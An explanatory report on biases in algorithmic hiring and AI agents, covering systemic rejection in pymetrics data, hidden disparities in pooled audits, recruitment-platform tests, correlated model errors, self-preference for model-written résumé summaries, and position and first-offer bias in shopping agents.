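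Of the people who applied for four jobs, 10 per cent got no recommendation, compared with 4 per cent of those who applied for ten. The average job turned down 41.8 per cent of applications. If every decision had been independent, with that same chance of rejection, about 3 per cent of people applying for four jobs would have been rejected for all four (0.418⁴), and 0.02 per cent of those applying for ten would have been rejected for all ten. A more careful comparison, using each job's actual rejection rate, also showed that more people were rejected for every job they applied for than independent decisions would produce.

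Part of the explanation is that different employers shared 42 of the models, and a model gives the same applicant the same score every time. But few people applied to two employers that used the same model. More often, different models gave similar weight to the same game results, which pymetrics reused for 330 days.

Some of the excess could also come from applicants who were a poor fit for every job they tried. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of applicants' quality, but they compared their data with an earlier experiment in which economists sent 83,000 applications from invented people to 108 large American companies. In that experiment, the share of applicants rejected everywhere was almost exactly what independent decisions would produce. The researchers suggest that the excess may therefore be peculiar to centralised algorithms. However, the comparison is less informative than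 it looks, because the economists designed their invented applicants to be about equally appealing, which left few weak ones for the companies to agree on.

The researchers also had pymetrics run 939 real applicants through 495 of its models. Every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them, but people don't apply for every job. When the researchers limited each person to models that shared other applicants with the ones that person had actually faced, it took 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected by every model below 0.1 per cent, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. All these figures count recommendations, so they don't show how many people ended up without a job.

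### What pooled figures hid

Under the four-fifths rule in American discrimination guidelines, a selection process needs scrutiny if one group's success rate is less than 80 per cent of the most successful group's and the difference is statistically significant. Across all the pymetrics data, the models recommended 52.5 per cent of applications from Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of those from white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes. Researchers from pymetrics had earlier published similar pooled results and found no problem.

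When each job was tested separately, however, about 10.6 per cent of the jobs with enough data failed the test for Black applicants and 5.3 per cent failed it for Asian applicants. These jobs received 26 per cent of all applications from Black applicants and 15 per cent of those from Asian applicants. If the models for these jobs had recommended both groups at the rate of the most successful group, they would have recommended about 40,800 more applications.

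Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' summary for general readers, explains the discrepancy using the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse work but seldom for finance. Here is the same example with invented numbers.

| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Ratio to the higher rate |
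|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 80 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.75 for white applicants |
| Finance job | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.67 for Black applicants |
| Both together | 120 of 200 | 120 of 200 | 1.00 |

The test identifies disparities that need an explanation, but it does not prove that an employer broke the law. Only about 40 per cent of applicants stated their race, so the researchers probably missed some of the affected jobs. They add that official guidance for New York City's law on hiring algorithms appears to let a vendor merge data from many employers before an audit, which would hide this kind of disparity.

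Pooling results could hide a cognitive bias in the same way. DeepSeek-V3.1 favoured the first summary in one prompt layout and the second in another. If half of a vendor's customers used each layout, an audit of their combined results might find little position bias, even though most of their close decisions depended on order.

### Two recruitment platforms

Language models already screen real job applications. In January and February 2026, the campaign group Privacy International tested two commercial platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, and published the results that July in *Humanless Resources?*. One staff member applied for a post as legal officer and another for a post as technologist. The group created ten identical listings for each post, and each applicant sent the same CV to all ten.

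Both platforms gave different scores to identical CVs. On Talenteria, the differences were large enough to make the difference between an interview and a rejection. This is noise rather than bias, but someone who applies only once can still lose an interview because of it.

Both platforms also scored CVs written by ChatGPT above the applicants' own. This may reflect the shared preference for model-written text, but the CVs also differed in content. According to Privacy International's *Technical Annex* (2026), the applicants' own CVs were bare lists of education and work, while ChatGPT was given the full job advert and wrote its version from it. In its published reply, Talenteria (2026) said that a CV tailored to an advert may score higher because it contains more matching terms, whoever wrote it.

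Testing two more CVs would separate the explanations, one that a person had tailored to the advert and one that ChatGPT had written without seeing it. Even if matching terms explain the whole difference, the result is awkward for the platforms, because the higher-scoring CVs had fewer facts that a recruiter could check. ChatGPT's CVs left out names of companies and universities that the applicants' own CVs included.

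The tests used only two applicants, so they can't show how common either problem is. The software has also changed. Talenteria said it used GPT-4-generation OpenAI models at the time, now uses the GPT-5 family, and has revised its scoring. It also said recruiters can override a score, and it describes its product as support for recruiters, who remain responsible for decisions. How much recruiters actually decide may vary. *Key findings*, from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, describes a tension between efficient hiring and meaningful human involvement, which was most noticeable when employers rejected people.

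### How often do models make the same mistake?

Employers that use different models might expect independent opinions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this expectation on two large collections of answers to multiple-choice questions, one from 71 models and one from 349. For each pair of models, they counted how often both had picked the same wrong answer on the questions both had got wrong.

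In the collection of 71 models, each question had three wrong answers, so two models that were both wrong would choose the same answer a third of the time by chance. They did so 60 per cent of the time. In the larger collection, they did so 42 per cent of the time, compared with about 13 per cent by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. When two apparently unrelated models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, were both wrong, they gave the same answer 99.87 per cent of the time.

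Random guessing is a low standard of comparison, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Suppose 75 per cent of mistaken models fall for one answer, 15 per cent for another and 10 per cent for the last. Two models that err independently then match with probability

0.75² + 0.15² + 0.10² ≈ 0.60

which is the observed average. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike. The differences between pairs are harder to explain this way. If tempting answers were the only cause, a shared developer should make no difference to two equally accurate models.

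The researchers then had 20 older models from five companies rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions. In one simulation, 20 employers had the same vacancy, and each interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model rated highest. If all the employers used the same model, 75 per cent of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20 per cent got none, compared with 0.3 per cent if employers picked applicants at random. Some of these rejections may be justified, since a résumé can be a poor fit for the job.

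In a second simulation, each employer had one job to fill, so the number of people hired was fixed. The results mostly confirmed the theory of monoculture. With one shared model, the best applicants, as rated by people, were less likely to find a job than in markets with several models, but those who did were more likely to get an employer they preferred. Sending 30 applications instead of one roughly doubled an applicant's chances under a shared model and multiplied them by about seven when employers chose at random. Employers did best when each used a recent model from a different company. The mistakes of these models were more alike than those of randomly chosen models, but there were fewer of them.

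### Training that makes models agree

Newer evidence suggests that training raw models to be useful assistants also makes them more alike. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared ten open-weight models, including Qwen 3.5, Gemma 3 and Ministral 3, before and after this training. Each model repeatedly chose which of two invented applicants to interview, across 76 occupations. The researchers varied one applicant's name and graduation date to suggest different combinations of race, sex and age.

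Systemic exclusion rose from 5.6 per cent of applicants with the raw models to 17.3 per cent with the trained ones. Part of the rise probably occurred because the trained models were better at choosing applicants whose skills and experience fitted the job, which would make their choices more alike.

But the trained models were 3.6 per cent less likely than the raw models to call back older applicants, and this shift appeared in eight of the ten. Exclusion ranged from 12.2 to 21.7 per cent across demographic groups, mostly because of age. In the Olmo models, whose developer publishes versions from each stage of training, the age bias grew during training on sample replies. That stage also improved the choice of well-matched applicants the most, so a developer could not simply leave it out.

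The study reveals little about cognitive biases because the researchers ran every comparison ten times in each order to cancel out position bias. The exclusion rates therefore apply to employers who do the same. An employer who runs each comparison only once could exclude different people.

### Applicants who use the employer's model

Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested self-preference on 2,245 real résumés from a website, using résumés written before language models were in common use. Nine models each read the résumés with the opening summaries removed and wrote a new summary of 30 to 80 words for each one. Each model then compared its own summary with the human-written original, shown in random order, and chose the stronger candidate.

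The paper measures self-preference as the gap between a model's chance of choosing its own summary and its chance of choosing the other. A gap of 82 points means the model chooses its own summary 91 per cent of the time and the person's 9 per cent. Before adjustment for quality, eight of the nine models had gaps between 26 and 98 points. The next table gives the adjusted gaps and the equivalent choice rates.

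| Model | Gap after adjustment, in points | Own summary chosen, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 | 91 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 79 | 89 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 78 | 89 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 | 86 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68 | 84 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 67 | 83 |
| Mistral-7B | 28 | 64 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12 | 56 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −1 | 49 |

These gaps are very large, so it matters whether the adjustment removed differences in quality. The researchers controlled for length, tone, grammar and similarity to the rest of the résumé, but none of these directly measures which qualifications a summary mentions. In a published example, the applicant's own summary describes a friendly attitude and a talent for solving network problems. GPT-4o's version mentions a university degree, two languages and work as a teacher, nursing aide, receptionist and cook. All of this was in the original résumé, but the judges saw only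 the summaries, so a fair judge asked to choose the stronger candidate would have had good reason to pick GPT-4o's version.

In a further check, Xu and colleagues paid 18 people to compare summaries, and found that GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B consistently chose the summaries they had written themselves, even where people thought the applicant's was better. This is stronger evidence than the statistical controls, but the people had a different task. They could open the full résumé and judged which summary represented it more effectively, whereas the models picked a candidate without seeing the résumé. A summary that added a degree could therefore have helped more with the models, because they couldn't find the degree elsewhere.

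In the other check, the models polished the applicant's summary instead of writing a new one, and were told to preserve the person's experience and qualifications. Self-preference generally shrank but remained, and for some models the unadjusted gap still exceeded 90 points. Added facts are therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect. Differences in quality still could, because the models were told to improve the text and may have succeeded. Together, the checks make some bias towards model-written summaries likely, though its size remains uncertain.

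It is also unclear how much of the bias is self-preference. When the alternative came from another model, the gaps were much smaller. After adjustment, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries over GPT-4o's by 12 points, but GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's to its own. With human verdicts as the standard, the only significant self-preference was Llama-3.3-70B's, which favoured its own summaries over GPT-4o's by 13 points. No judge chose between a person's summary and another model's, a comparison that Laurito and colleagues' experiment included, so it is unclear whether applicants would gain from using the employer's model in particular or any good model.

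### A simulated shortlist and two remedies

To estimate the effect on hiring, the researchers simulated shortlists in 24 occupations, 30 times each. Five people each appeared twice in a pool of ten, once with their own summary and once with the judge's, and the judge picked four. The versions with the judge's summary were 23 to 60 per cent more likely to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation. The advantage was largest in fields such as sales and accounting and smallest in agriculture and car repair. The doubts about quality apply to these figures too. The figures also depend on the mix of applicants, because the advantage over others would disappear if everyone used the same model.

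Two remedies reduced the bias. Telling the judge not to consider or infer whether a person or an AI had written the text cut the adjusted gap from 79 to 30 points for Llama-3.3-70B, but only from 82 to 61 for GPT-4o and from 72 to 60 for DeepSeek-V3. A majority vote among the judge and the two smallest Llama models cut all three gaps to between 23 and 30 points.

The vote works largely by adding noise. Suppose a judge picks its own summary with probability p, and two others choose at random. The judge's summary wins if both others pick it, which happens a quarter of the time, or if they disagree and the judge picks it. Its probability of winning is 1/4 + p/2, so the gap between its chances of winning and losing falls by half, from 2p − 1 to p − 1/2. The smallest Llama chose its own summary 49 per cent of the time and the other 56 per cent, so both chose almost at random. An employer who adopted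 this remedy would reduce bias towards model-written text, but would also let near-random votes overrule the better judge when it was right.

### Where a product stands on the page

Position bias has been measured more clearly in shopping. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop that showed eight products in two rows of four. An AI agent looked at the page and bought one product for a customer with no stated preferences. The researchers ran 500 trials for each of eight kinds of product, from toothpaste to washing machines, and randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels.

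They analysed the choices with an extension of the formula for paired comparisons. Each product j gets a total U_j, which adds up terms for its row, column, price, rating and other features, and

P(j is chosen) = exp(U_j) / Σ exp(U_k)

where the sum covers all eight products. For GPT-4.1, the top row adds 1.045 and the first column adds 1.122, compared with the bottom row and the last column. The model is therefore e^(1.045 + 1.122), or almost nine, times as likely to choose a product in the top left corner as an identical one in the bottom right. Putting the published estimates into the formula gives the following chances, in per cent, for eight products that differ only in position. Without position bias, each would be 12.5.

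| Model and row | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, top | 11 | 27 | 23 | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, bottom | 3 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| GPT-4.1, top | 37 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| GPT-4.1, bottom | 13 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, top | 13 | 8 | 20 | 17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, bottom | 9 | 6 | 14 | 12 |

All three models favoured the top row, but they differed in which columns they favoured. Telling an agent to ignore position made no significant difference. The bias also persisted when agents received a plain list of product data instead of a picture of the page, so it doesn't come only from how models process images.

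The preference can change when a developer updates a model. The preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the bottom row and the official release favoured the top, so a test of the preview would have predicted the wrong direction for the release. The update also shifted sales between products. If many customers relied on that model, a seller could gain or lose much of its trade overnight without changing its product. All three models date from 2025, so the table can't be used to predict what current agents will buy.

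Some of the agents' choices were mistakes. When one product was rated 0.1 higher than seven otherwise identical ones, Claude Sonnet 4 bought one of the others in 28.7 per cent of trials and GPT-4.1 did so in 15.1 per cent. The agents made fewer mistakes when the differences in rating or price were larger, as one would expect if small biases matter most when options are close.

Sellers may also learn to exploit shopping agents' preferences. Allouah and colleagues had another AI rewrite product descriptions to attract the agents. In a quarter of the experiments, a single rewrite significantly increased the product's share of sales. The average gain was between 2.5 and 6 percentage points, depending on the agent.

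### The first offer

A shopping agent may also have to ask for offers and decide when to stop waiting. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, simulated a market with invented customers and businesses, such as Mexican restaurants. Customers' agents searched for businesses, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents, received proposals and paid. Every model tested strongly favoured the first proposal, which made responding quickly 10 to 30 times as advantageous as offering better quality.

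This resembles position bias, but the cause could be different. An agent that accepts the first offer may never consider another, which is closer to the satisficing that Krosnick and Alwin described in people. Accepting quickly can be sensible when waiting has drawbacks and the offers are similar. An experiment could separate these explanations by delivering all the proposals at once and varying only their order in the prompt. If the first proposal kept its advantage, the reason would not be that the agent accepted it before the others arrived.

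A marketplace can easily shuffle a page of products, but shuffling doesn't help if the agent pays before the second offer arrives. The marketplace would have to hold all the offers until a deadline. Otherwise, businesses would have a reason to spend money on answering faster instead of improving what they sell.

### The measurement nobody has made

None of these studies measured position bias or self-preference across a whole population of real decisions, and apparently no other published study has. The pymetrics records cover real decisions, but the models that made them judged game results. Privacy International tested real platforms, but with only two applicants. The experiments on résumés and products measured language models' biases on tasks the researchers had set up.

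The missing study of position bias is feasible. A vendor would need to save its prompts, including the order of the applicants, and keep access to the exact model version it used. Researchers could then rerun a sample of past decisions twice, once with the applicants in the original order and once with the order reversed. The first rerun would show how many decisions change through noise alone. Bommasani and colleagues did something similar when they had pymetrics score past applicants with models that had never assessed them. Unlike many language models, though, pymetrics' models always give the same scores when rerun.

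Self-preference would be harder to measure, because employers rarely know whether an applicant used a model to write a CV, or which one. Researchers could have several models polish a sample of real CVs, check that the facts were unchanged, and rerun them through the employer's system. This would show how strongly the system reacts to model-written prose. To estimate how many people lost an interview because of that reaction, researchers would also need to know how the applicants wrote their CVs, perhaps by asking them.
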